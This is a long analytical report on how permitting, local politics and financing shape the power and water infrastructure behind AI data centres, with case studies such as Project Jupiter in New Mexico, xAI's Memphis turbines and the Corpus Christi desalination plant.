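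The October rulings appear to weaken xAI's legal position, but building first has so far benefited the company commercially. When the judge rejected the exemption, some of the turbines had been on site for over a year and the company had already agreed to remove them. Unless a court imposes a large penalty, other companies may conclude that it's cheaper to build first and dispute the permit requirements later. They would have more trouble using the same argument, though, because an EPA rule from January 2026 confirmed that the federal exemption for portable engines excludes turbines that would generate about 1 MW or more. Piston engines still qualify if they are removed from the site within 12 months.

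### Project Jupiter's three designs

Project Jupiter's developers tried to keep emissions just under the permitting threshold. In November 2025, Acoma applied for permits for two gas plants, East and West. East would have nine large turbines totalling about 2.4 GW, and West would have 54 smaller ones totalling 1.7 GW. At full capacity, East could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but Acoma asked for a cap of 248.90 tons.

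The New Mexico Environment Department rejected that cap in its *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025). It wrote that a limit 1.1 tons below the threshold was "not practically enforceable" and that the nearby West plant would emit about the same amount. Acoma lowered both caps to 245 tons. On 22 January 2026 the department ruled the applications complete and said it intended to issue the permits by 22 April.

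It's hard to see why a cap of 245 tons would be enforceable if one of 248.9 was not, especially since every turbine would have had continuous monitors. A resident, Maleena Light, made a better objection in a written comment, arguing that the law should treat the project's two plants as a single source. Their caps added up to 490 tons, almost twice the threshold.

The department received about 7,155 comments for and against the plants. Most of the comments staff had read by late March asked for a hearing, and Hollenberg (2026) recommended one in *Request for Public Hearing Determination for Air Quality Permit Applications*. On 27 April the developers withdrew both applications. The same day, Yucca Growth Infrastructure applied to power the campus with fuel cells.

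The fuel cells would emit 37.2 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 92% less than the two turbine plants' caps, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10883* (2026). They would also emit 161 tons of carbon monoxide, enough to require a Title V permit but not a major-source review. The department expected to decide by 25 August but later extended the deadline to 23 November.

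Most of the trouble after that concerned the hearing. The hearing officer, Max Shepherd, set it for 19 October, then moved it up to 14 September after the developer complained that the later date left the department too little time to decide. Opponents said they couldn't prepare in time and tried to disqualify him (Source NM, *Contested New Mexico hearing officer for Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing*, 2026). On 23 August the state's Supreme Court paused the case after an environmental group argued that a hearing was premature while the gas pipeline lacked approval. Shepherd stepped down the next day. On 17 September the court rejected the challenge without explanation and lifted the pause (Bowling, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026). The hearing was rescheduled for 7 December, so trying to hold it five weeks early may well have lost more time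 than it could have saved.

In October Oracle changed the design again, promising to cap the fuel cells' output at 1,600 MW although 2,462 MW would be installed. It said this would reduce greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, according to Source NM's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). That 35% cut matches the cut in permitted output, because Oracle is promising to run the fuel cells less rather than make them cleaner. Critics questioned the 862 MW of extra capacity, but an off-grid plant needs plenty of spares.

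Their doubts about the emissions figures are harder to dismiss. Bloom, the manufacturer, tested one 65-kilowatt cell and multiplied the result by 37,800. The main problem is that one cell may not be typical of thousands, especially as they age. Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, argued that the multiplication could magnify a small mistake almost 40,000 times. That is true of the error in tons, but the plant's total grows by the same factor, so a 5% error would remain 5%. The department also had doubts about the air modelling. After new results indicated much higher pollutant concentrations, one of its lawyers questioned whether the original assumptions were defensible.

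The department told the hearing officer on 22 October that the application was "not ready for primetime". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Yucca gave up its right to a decision by 23 November rather than risk a denial. On 3 November the company and the department jointly asked to cancel the December hearing so that staff could review the new design. The deadline passed without a hearing or a permit. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the department could not estimate how long its review would take. The decision will probably fall to the administration of governor-elect Deb Haaland, who plans to pause large data-centre projects on her first day in office.

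Nebius also switched to fuel cells for its New Jersey data centre. Its development partner had planned to use 400 MW of ship engines but repeatedly failed to get a minor-source permit for them.

### Water discharge and federal reviews

A desalination plant that takes its power from the grid burns little or no fuel, so its main permits concern water. It needs a Clean Water Act permit to discharge brine, and the regulator has to judge the effect on marine life. The Army Corps of Engineers usually has to approve any intake or outfall in navigable water. These permits also go through public comment. They don't have to be slow if nobody opposes them. For example, xAI had Clean Water Act permits for its Memphis recycling plant three months after breaking ground.

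A project that needs a federal agency's approval may also need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. If the agency expects no significant environmental effects, it can write a fairly short environmental assessment. Otherwise it has to write a full environmental impact statement. A state air permit does not by itself trigger this review, which is one reason a gas plant on private land in Texas can proceed so quickly. Interstate pipelines do require one, and agencies work at very different speeds. The Green Chile pipeline got its 14-day federal land review but was still waiting for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ten months after the filing.

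### Avoidable delay or protection

Critics of permitting can draw several arguments from Jupiter. One of the developers' lawyers reportedly said at a scheduling conference that her client would lose $325 million for every month the permit was late. The figure comes from a report by the project's opponents, and the lawyer disputes their claim that she was pressing the state to bypass its procedures, according to The New Mexican's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). The department's preliminary review had also found that even the turbine plants would meet air quality standards. And since 250 tons is a legal threshold, not a point where the danger to health suddenly changes, effort spent on cutting emissions from 251 tons to 249 does little to protect health.

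But the review also made the project much cleaner. Permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides fell from 490 tons to 37, and of fine particles from 434 tons to 75. The turbines would have used about a million gallons of water a day, while Oracle says the fuel cells and the cooling system together will use about as much as nine households. The developers may have switched mainly to save time, but without the permit rules they would have had little reason to switch. The doubts about the modelling emerged only because the department and its critics kept asking questions after the draft permit was issued.

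People who share an aquifer have a similar interest in being heard. New Mexico approved an emergency well for Jupiter's construction without first holding a public hearing, in a region where a legal settlement requires large cuts in groundwater pumping. The Center for Biological Diversity challenged the approval, but the Supreme Court rejected that challenge too.

In Memphis, neither side's health evidence is as strong as its rhetoric. Researchers have long established that nitrogen oxides and fine particles make asthma worse. Kordon (2026), a law student, describes South Memphis in *Musk Mucking Up Memphis* as a largely Black, low-income area with high asthma rates, near a steel mill, an oil refinery and a gas power plant. Those are good reasons not to add more pollution there. But the asthma and most of the industry were there before xAI, and Kordon cites no measurements of the turbines'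 effect on anyone's health. xAI avoided a major-source permit review, which usually requires a year of air monitoring before turbines start. That monitoring would have made the turbines' effect much easier to measure, and the results might have cleared xAI.

The permit process seems worth having, though not if it takes as long as it did in New Mexico. The year of delay there was avoidable under the rules. The developers began with a design that depended on two caps just under the threshold, changed it twice and left almost no time for objections.

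### Steps that faster paperwork cannot shorten

| Step | Time | Can faster paperwork shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 30 days for each of Jupiter's filings | Yes |
| State's decision in New Mexico | Up to 90 days, or 180 for a major source | Yes, because these are maximums |
| Public comment | At least 30 days, and often 60 in New Mexico | No |
| Preparing for a hearing in New Mexico | First filings due 30 days before it starts | No |
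| Air monitoring for a major source | Usually a year | No, but the developer can start early or may be able to use existing data |
| Objections to a Title V permit | 45 days for the EPA, then 60 for the public | No, but the plant can usually run meanwhile |
| Court challenge | No fixed length | Only slightly |

Even if the developer and the department did all their own work instantly, a disputed minor-source permit in New Mexico would still take two or three months. Only a change in the law could shorten the comment periods, or replace them with a standard permit as Texas has done. AI could draft applications and help officials read 7,155 comments, but it also makes objecting easier. One Las Cruces resident is using ChatGPT to represent himself in a lawsuit over Project Jupiter, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*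 (2026).

By a rough estimate, faster paperwork could have saved Jupiter at most 47 days out of more than a year. Acoma's first application was marked incomplete for 36 days, and Yucca took 11 days to answer questions about the second. Applying for fuel cells at the start would have saved the 161 days the developers spent on the turbine applications.

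## Governments that block building and governments that speed it

A plant can meet every limit in its permits and still never open because voters or their elected officials oppose it. Permit officials compare an application with written standards, so a developer who fails can usually redesign the plant and try again. Political consent has no such standard, so a town council can refuse to rezone farmland because residents dislike the noise or fear higher electricity bills, and a new council can withdraw what the old one promised. Corpus Christi's desalination plant already had its state permits when the council voted it down.

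Many governments have used moratoriums, which temporarily stop officials from approving a whole class of projects. A 180-day moratorium delays projects, while a ten-year one is in practice a refusal for any company that wants power this decade.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there declined to make the city hold public hearings before it approves large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, but they did not vote to approve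 a data centre.

Ohio had about half of the measures. The cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote. Most measures elsewhere were narrower, and a common one capped a site's electrical demand at 25 MW, one-fortieth of the demand of a 1 GW campus.

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it. A data centre whose evaporative cooling uses 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour would reach that limit at about 9 MW. A dry-cooled campus a hundred times larger might stay below it, so a developer could perhaps avoid the ban by choosing dry cooling.

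Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but the industry lost these votes badly whatever the true ratio was. An AI-driven company could write more leaflets and answer every resident's question within seconds, but that seems unlikely to have changed many minds, and some residents might object more strongly to a company run by AI.

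The direct effect of the measures is small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes in total, roughly 6,000 per measure, so most of these places are small towns in a country with about 36,000 municipalities and townships. State law also often protects projects that already have their approvals. National Law Review suggests that approved sites are gaining value because they will face fewer new competitors, which would mean the bans modestly benefit the AI companies that built first.

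The effect on politicians may be larger. In an NBC exit poll that Engadget cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Slade and colleagues, who write for the campaign group More Perfect Union, found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress and six for governor who had backed moratoriums. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so the count does not show that the issue won those races.

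Estimates of how much investment local opposition blocks or delays are poor. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Those totals are old, and they sum developers' announced budgets. Many announced projects would have failed anyway for lack of a tenant or a grid connection, so the totals probably overstate what opponents stopped.

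### New York, Pennsylvania and Texas

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered its environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* explains that the pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The order exempts applications that were complete by 14 July and does not affect local permits. The legislature has passed a stricter bill with a 20 MW threshold, which Hochul has not signed.

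New York is also drafting terms for its consent. The draft framework suggests that developers contribute $1 million to the host community for every megawatt of demand, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026). For a 1 GW campus that is $1 billion, or 30 to 37 days of the income Cleanview estimates for a gigawatt of computing. An AI company in a hurry would probably pay. If communities accept such offers, some apparent refusals will turn out to have been bargaining.

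Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, once courted data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he turned against the industry as opposition grew in both parties. His *Executive Order 2026-05* of 18 August (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) covers projects above 25 MW. The state will issue environmental permits for these projects only after the town has given all its zoning approvals.

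Developers always needed those local approvals, but they could seek them while the state reviewed their permit applications. Under the order, they can now do so only if they sign a binding agreement on energy costs, transparency, jobs and pollution. Otherwise, the state does not begin its review until the town has finished. If the town takes 12 months and the state takes nine, a developer that signs waits about 12 months and one that doesn't waits about 21. If the town refuses approval, neither gets a state permit. The same order tells officials to find ways to speed up permits for clean power plants on old industrial land.

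Texas matters most because many of the largest campuses are there. Governor Greg Abbott supported data centres until a few months before he turned against them, according to La Razón's *Centros de datos en Texas enfrentan futuro incierto tras victoria demócrata* (2026). The audit behind his August freeze on grid connections also covers each project's tax breaks, water use and effects on neighbours (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). On 21 September he also halted state environmental permits for data centres (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). This halt could affect off-grid projects, which escaped the August freeze but need air permits.

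The permit halt lasted eight weeks. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the state was issuing permits again by 16 November, while the grid pause was apparently still in force at the end of the month. The audit also showed how much of the queue is speculative. ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW from its first group study. Utility commissioners are due to discuss the results on 17 December.

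Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to go further. According to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026), she takes office on 19 January and plans to block all new data-centre approvals until the legislature passes rules on electricity, water, tax breaks and local consent. The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) quotes her saying communities should have "a seat at the table". She does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A bill that most state senators support would take effect on 1 September 2027 and set many of the rules she wants. Blocking approvals until then would delay new projects by more than seven months.

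### What Washington has changed

The federal government, by contrast, is trying to speed up construction. President Trump's July 2025 executive order told agencies to review permits for large data centres faster (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). The order applies to projects that add more than 100 MW of demand, among others, and covers the power plants and lines that serve them. It also told agencies to offer federal land, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. The administration is considering about 35 data centres on public land, according to *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, an analysis by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the new permitting law.

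That law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next*, 2026). The House passed it on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). CBS News calls it the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades (*Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). Unions, clean-energy firms and fossil-fuel groups backed it. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, as did most Democrats in Congress.

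The law keeps the existing limits of one year for a short federal environmental review and two years for a full one. According to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), it also gives participating agencies 90 days after the review is published to decide on any remaining approvals, and generally requires agencies to point out gaps in an application within 60 days. A project that uses all the time allowed for a full review and the later approvals could therefore still wait 27 months, longer than a typical data centre takes to build.

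The new limits on lawsuits may matter more than the deadlines. The Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) describes the bill shortly before its final amendments. Under that version, opponents would have 150 days to file certain challenges and would generally need to have raised the issue during the comment period. A court that found an environmental review faulty would usually send it back to the agency without cancelling the approval. NRDC points to a data centre on public land in Nevada that a judge halted because the administration had tried to skip the full review process. It reads the law as preventing judges from doing that, even if an agency carries out no review at all. If so, the law removes one way to stop a project and much of an agency's reason to do the review properly.

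Another provision stops later administrations from revoking permits. Holland & Knight notes that it protects only projects with final approval, but it spares them a political risk that could last for decades. In return, data centres must pay for the grid upgrades they require. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) adds that they must provide financial guarantees before a utility builds for them.

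Washington still cannot approve a whole project by itself.

| Approval | Who decides | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate gas pipeline | FERC | Approve it and let the owner condemn land, even state land; states keep a review limited to water quality |
| Interstate transmission line | Mostly states until now | FERC can permit more of these lines itself under the new law |
| Use of federal land | The agency that manages it | Lease it to a developer, who usually still needs state air and water permits |
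| Air permit | State or local agency | Loosen federal standards, though states may keep stricter ones |
| Connection of a data centre to the grid | Utility, grid operator and state regulator | Set rules for most regional grids, but not for most of Texas |
| Right to pump groundwater | State | Very little |
| Zoning and building permits on private land | Town or county | No general power to override; the state legislature usually can |

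Congress could take over more of these decisions. Giulia McHenry, an AT&T executive, told the conference Saxena covered that federal permitting rules should override conflicting state ones. The new Democratic majorities seem unlikely to agree, at least for data centres. For now, the Commerce Department is exploring voluntary guidance for states.

Developers can avoid a town council's zoning vote by building on federal land, but much of that land is in the dry West, far from power lines and cities. A developer there may need its own pipeline, water supply and workers' housing.

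### Four builds with the state's help

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames permitting for most of the seven to ten years it takes to complete an American transmission line. A fair test of such claims is a project that a government wanted badly enough to remove the permitting obstacles.

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Workers drove the first pile for one at Wilhelmshaven on 5 May and finished the jetty 194 days later, and the terminal opened on 17 December. A law passed in May let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals, cut the time for objections to a couple of weeks and sent lawsuits straight to the highest administrative court. Crews could start before the final permits arrived.

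Germany also had a head start on the physical work. It chartered an existing ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, which carried the equipment that turns the liquid back into gas. A new ship like this takes two or three years to build. Crews added a berth to an existing jetty and laid only about 26 kilometres of pipeline. A second terminal at Wilhelmshaven, covered by the same law, was planned for the winter of 2023–24 but did not start up until 2025. Before the war, Germany had faced commercial obstacles as well as legal ones. The energy company Uniper had shelved an earlier terminal at Wilhelmshaven in 2020 because too few customers would commit to using it.

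Some of that speed harmed other people. Environmental groups objected to the chlorinated water that the ship discharged near the Wadden Sea, a protected coast. European buyers also outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for gas cargoes in 2022, and both countries had power cuts.

Tesla's Shanghai factory took about eight months to build, counted from the construction permit to the finished building. The widely quoted figure of 168 days counts only working days. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. The city supplied industrial land, state banks lent most of the money, and inspectors approved parts of the plant while crews were still building others. In return, Tesla had to pay 2.23 billion yuan a year in taxes from the end of 2023 or give back the land. Tesla was also copying a production line it already ran in California. It's hard to know how much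 the factory harmed its neighbours, since they had little chance to object. The case is weak evidence about power plants, because a car factory needs no equipment that takes as long to get as a gas turbine.

China's power sector is better evidence. The country added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including about 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. Solar panels and wind turbines average well below their rated output, but at typical Chinese running hours the new ones would still average very roughly 70 GW, more than all the world's data centres used that year. Developers connected 93 GW of solar in May alone, rushing to finish before a change in the prices they would receive.

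In China, provincial governments approve most of these projects and compete to host them, while state companies build the long-distance lines. Chinese factories make nearly all the equipment, and changing American permit law would not reproduce that manufacturing capacity. Even so, a Chinese nuclear reactor takes five or six years from first concrete to the grid. SEIA puts the American average at 15.3 years, including development, so perhaps half or more of the American time is avoidable. The rest is mostly construction. R Street hopes AI will help cut American nuclear permitting from a decade to 18 months, but even at China's building speed, the whole project would take about seven years.

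People in the way of Chinese projects have little protection. In February 2024, police detained hundreds of Tibetans who had protested against the Kamtok dam, which would flood villages and old monasteries. China is also building many new coal plants, whose pollution affects people who had no say in them.

The Taweelah desalination plant in Abu Dhabi can make 909,200 cubic metres of fresh water a day, eight times the planned output of Corpus Christi's Inner Harbor plant. A state company agreed to buy the water for 30 years, and the site was an existing power and water complex on the coast, so the developer, ACWA Power, did not have to find land or a customer, or seek consent. Building and testing still took about three years, from the signing of the main contracts in 2019 to the first delivery of water in 2022, and the plant took longer to reach full output.

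Taweelah cost roughly $870 million, or $3.6 million per million gallons of daily capacity, compared with $33 million per million gallons at Inner Harbor. Permits cannot explain most of this ninefold gap. Taweelah is much larger, shares a site with other plants and relied on low-paid migrant labour. Its brine goes into the Gulf, which is shallow, already saltier than the ocean and shared by eight countries.

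These cases suggest that a determined government can cut years of waiting when the equipment already exists, but much less when it doesn't. In the hypothetical gas-plant schedule from the start of this report, even instant permits would not let the plant open any sooner, because it would still need to wait for its turbine.

### Competition and opposition

Governments that refuse to allow building might give way once they see others getting the investment. An AI company needs only one government to agree, and it can look in a neighbouring state, as xAI did for Colossus 2's power plant. Saxena reports that Texas exempts data-centre equipment from its 6.25% sales tax if the owner invests at least $200 million and creates as few as 20 jobs. Elon Musk responded to the Texas election by posting that data centres in space looked attractive, according to Infobae.

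Some recent limits on building have been brief or mild. Texas resumed its environmental permits before the audit was complete. Hochul chose a 50 MW threshold, although the legislature had voted for 20 MW. Congress passed the permitting law within a month of the ballot measures. Germany's reversal is perhaps the most striking, because a Green economy minister led the effort to build gas terminals without an environmental assessment.

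But opposition has grown along with construction. Abbott and Shapiro welcomed the industry when it was smaller, and Abbott turned against it after ERCOT's queue had swollen. An August 2026 Heatmap survey, cited by The New Republic, found that 75% of Americans oppose data centres in their communities. On-site power can make things worse for neighbours. Axios reported that when the Virginia data centre's turbines failed in July, residents complained of burning lungs and noise from the diesel generators, and a local official called for new laws to regulate them.

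The money doesn't reliably win people over either. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else, projects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them, but Saxena reports that this has not satisfied residents. A state treasury may gain from a campus while the people living next to it get the noise and, they suspect, higher bills. Governments compete for campuses mostly for the tax revenue, but they also answer to the neighbours, who vote.

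Local refusals would matter more if builders needed many more sites. The projects in ERCOT's top tier alone total 66.4 GW, more than nine times the most that the whole country has ever connected in a year. At that pace, shortages of equipment and grid capacity will probably stop more projects than refusals will, and a company that one town rejects can usually find another. But if AI companies wanted 1,000 GW in the United States and each willing county accepted 2 GW, they would need 500 counties, about one in six, and would soon be asking places that had already refused.

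A national moratorium would end competition between the states. Such a moratorium looks unlikely soon, because the 47 winning candidates who backed one would fill less than a tenth of the seats in Congress, and Trump could veto it. Even under a moratorium, AI companies could build abroad. OpenAI is already part of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where the government that wants the project also controls the land, the power and the water.

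## Capital

A power or water plant costs money for years before it earns any, so it needs financing in advance. An AI company can arrange that financing fairly easily for a gas plant, but a city may fail to arrange it for a desalination plant that costs a fifth as much.

### Equity, debt and a customer

The owners of a plant usually put in only part of its cost, as equity. They keep whatever the plant earns after everyone else is paid, and they lose their money first if it fails. Lenders supply the rest as debt, in return for fixed payments. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of data-centre buildings and their power equipment.

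Suppose a 1 GW gas plant costs $5 billion, and lenders provide three-quarters of that at 7.75% over 20 years. The owners then owe the lenders about $375 million a year. If the owners want a 15% return on their own $1.25 billion, the plant's cost of capital, averaged across debt and equity, is about 9.6%. More debt would lower the average, but lenders will provide even three-quarters only if a reliable customer has promised to pay for the power for many years.

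Many off-grid developers get stuck at the financing stage, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Lenders want a long contract with a creditworthy customer, but the customer won't sign without a credible schedule. The developer can't offer that schedule until it has reserved the equipment, which requires a deposit that lenders won't fund without a customer. On a $3 billion equipment order, a deposit of 10% to 15% comes to $300–450 million. While the developer looks for the money, other buyers take the delivery slots and the schedule slips further.

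So far, projects have escaped this circle when a wealthy backer put money at risk early. xAI built its own plant, probably with shareholders' money. Some large developers build the data centre and the power plant together, often for more than $20 billion per GW in total, and include both in the rent. Other customers sign separate contracts for the building and the power, and may have to pay for whichever is finished first while the other is late.

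A guarantor can also break the circle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the sale, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, partly because that part is also repaid last. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent. The loan for one of these sites, Lake Mariner, carries the 7.75% rate used in the example above.

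Most of that money bought chips and buildings, but a power developer's lenders also want to know who will pay if the customer can't. An AI-driven company would have more trouble than most answering this. It could draft the loan documents overnight, but it would have no history of repaying debts. Even Anthropic needed guarantees from its suppliers, and an AI-driven company would need a guarantor too unless it had a lot of cash.

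### Four kinds of builder

| Builder | Source of the money | What it has to show first | Who loses if the plant stands idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich AI company | Its own cash, shares and bonds | Nothing, if it pays cash | Its shareholders |
| Developer | Mostly debt, secured on the plant and the contract | A customer, key permits and equipment | Its owners, then its lenders or a guarantor |
| Regulated utility | Shares and bonds of the whole utility | That its customers need the plant | Often its other customers |
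| City | Bonds and state loans, repaid from water bills | That residents can and will pay | Residents |

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. At $5 billion per GW, that would buy 22 GW of off-grid power plants, more than five times what the United States now has running. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a complete 1 GW campus at $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment, so the same cash would buy fewer than three campuses. The cost of computers would therefore leave an AI company short of money long before the cost of power plants did.

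A regulated utility avoids the developer's circular problem. It borrows against all its income, and its customers usually have no other supplier. State regulators let it recover approved costs plus a profit, so lenders charge it less than they would a single project. In return, it has to convince the regulator that the plant is necessary, which takes time.

Cities can usually borrow most cheaply, because investors pay no federal income tax on the interest from most municipal bonds. States also offer subsidised loans, but these can run out, and demand has already exceeded the capacity of one Texas programme (Pierog, 2026, *Corpus Christi's crisis portends big water needs in Texas*). The loans can also distort a city's decisions. *Corpus Christi Could Owe Texas $235M for Failed Desalination Plant* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the city could owe the state $235 million for its unbuilt Inner Harbor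 plant, and that city leaders hoped to revive the project to avoid returning the money. Texas Public Radio reports that the drought hurt the city's credit ratings, which tends to make new borrowing more expensive.

### Twenty days or two hundred

Holbrook and colleagues argue that the cost of an off-grid plant hardly matters to an AI company. They put it at about $5 billion per GW. By their estimate, selling AI output to customers can bring in up to $100 billion per GW a year, with 90% or more left after the cost of serving those customers:

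$5 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 0.9) × 365 = 20 days

With $10 billion of revenue instead, the low end of Cleanview's estimate, the answer is ten times longer:

$5 billion ÷ ($10 billion × 0.9) × 365 = 203 days

The plant may also cost more than $5 billion. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of the company's data centres at $19.2 billion per GW, including their gas plants, while a typical building without chips costs $9–11 billion. The difference of $8–10 billion may cover more than power. If it covers only power, both payback times could roughly double.

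The revenue estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the reported figures put both OpenAI and Anthropic between them, nearer the low end. OpenAI says it had about 1.9 GW of computing in 2025, when its annualised revenue passed $20 billion, or about $11 billion per GW. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is a rate of $46 billion a year. Anthropic doesn't publish its capacity, but its Indiana campus alone had passed 1 GW by March. Its revenue was therefore at most $46 billion per GW, and probably well below that, because it also uses other sites.

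SemiAnalysis's $100 billion estimate covers only computers that serve paying customers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Nearly all the rest paid for training, research and internal use. If the same share of Anthropic's capacity served customers, and its total capacity was about 1.7 GW, it was earning $100 billion per GW of serving capacity. The estimate may therefore be about right for a gigawatt used only to serve customers, but far too high for an AI company's average gigawatt.

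The margin should also be read with caution. Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after serving costs, and 66% after also deducting marketing and partners' fees. Research spending used up the rest, and the company made a small operating loss over the half-year.

A more serious problem with the 200-day figure is that a company with so little revenue would not have a 90% margin. OpenAI has contracted to pay Oracle over $150 billion for 2.7 GW at two campuses. If those contracts run for five years, the bill is about $11 billion per GW a year, so a company earning $10 billion would lose money before paying its staff. It could build the plant only as long as investors kept covering its losses. Competition could push revenue down that far. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman points out that customers can easily switch from one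 company's AI to another's.

One way to value speed without guessing at revenue is to add up what an idle campus loses. Computing equipment for 1 GW costs about $28 billion on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. If it becomes obsolete in five years, it loses $5.6 billion of value a year whether or not it has power. Financing the whole $41 billion campus at 8% costs another $3.3 billion a year. A finished campus waiting for the grid would therefore lose $8.9 billion a year, and a $5 billion power plant would pay for itself by opening the campus seven months sooner. A careful company would reduce the loss by delaying its chip purchases, but the calculation helps explain why even an unprofitable AI company pays so much to avoid waiting for the grid.

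### What interest does to the price of water

The price that the City of Corpus Christi published for Inner Harbor in 2026 was $978.77 million, a quarter less than the previous contractor's estimate. To repay a loan in equal yearly amounts, the borrower pays

cost × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

each year, where i is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Over 30 years, that is $63.7 million a year at 5% and $103.8 million at 10%. At full output, 30 million gallons a day, the plant makes 10.95 billion gallons a year. The loan therefore adds about $5.80 to the cost of each thousand gallons at 5%, and $9.50 at 10%.

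Electricity would add roughly a dollar per thousand gallons, at 3.5 kWh per cubic metre and 7 cents per kWh. The city would also have to pay for staff, membranes and interest during construction. A household that used 9,000 gallons a month, all from this plant, would pay $52 a month towards the loan at the lower rate and $85 at the higher one. In practice the city would mix the water with cheaper supplies. It might also run the plant at half capacity in wet years, which would double the loan cost per gallon.

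Private owners pay nearly twice as much to borrow, according to Inside Climate News. A company borrowing at 10% would have to build Inner Harbor for about $600 million to match the city's cost at 5%. If Gil Hernandez is right that the city pays two to three times what a private builder does, a private owner could meet that figure and still make a profit. The price IDE plans to announce in January for its Harbor Island water will be a better guide than either side's claims.

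| | 1 GW off-grid gas plant | Inner Harbor desalination plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 billion | $979 million |
| Repayment period | 20 years | 30 years |
| Yearly payment at 5% | $401 million | $64 million |
| Yearly payment at 10% | $587 million | $104 million |
| Yearly revenue available | $10–100 billion from the computers it powers | $49 million, at the $4.50 per thousand gallons that large users pay |

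Doubling the interest rate adds $186 million a year to the cost of the power plant, which is less than 2% of the low revenue estimate. Revenue from selling Inner Harbor's water at the present industrial price would not cover the loan at either rate.

This difference comes more from the customers than from the technology. If the same gas plant sold its power to households, its capital cost would rise from 4.6 to 6.7 cents per kWh, excluding fuel, and a regulator might well refuse the plant. An AI campus could pay the full price of Inner Harbor's water without much trouble. But most cities have old reservoirs and wells that supply water for much less, and their residents can vote out a council that raises their bills.

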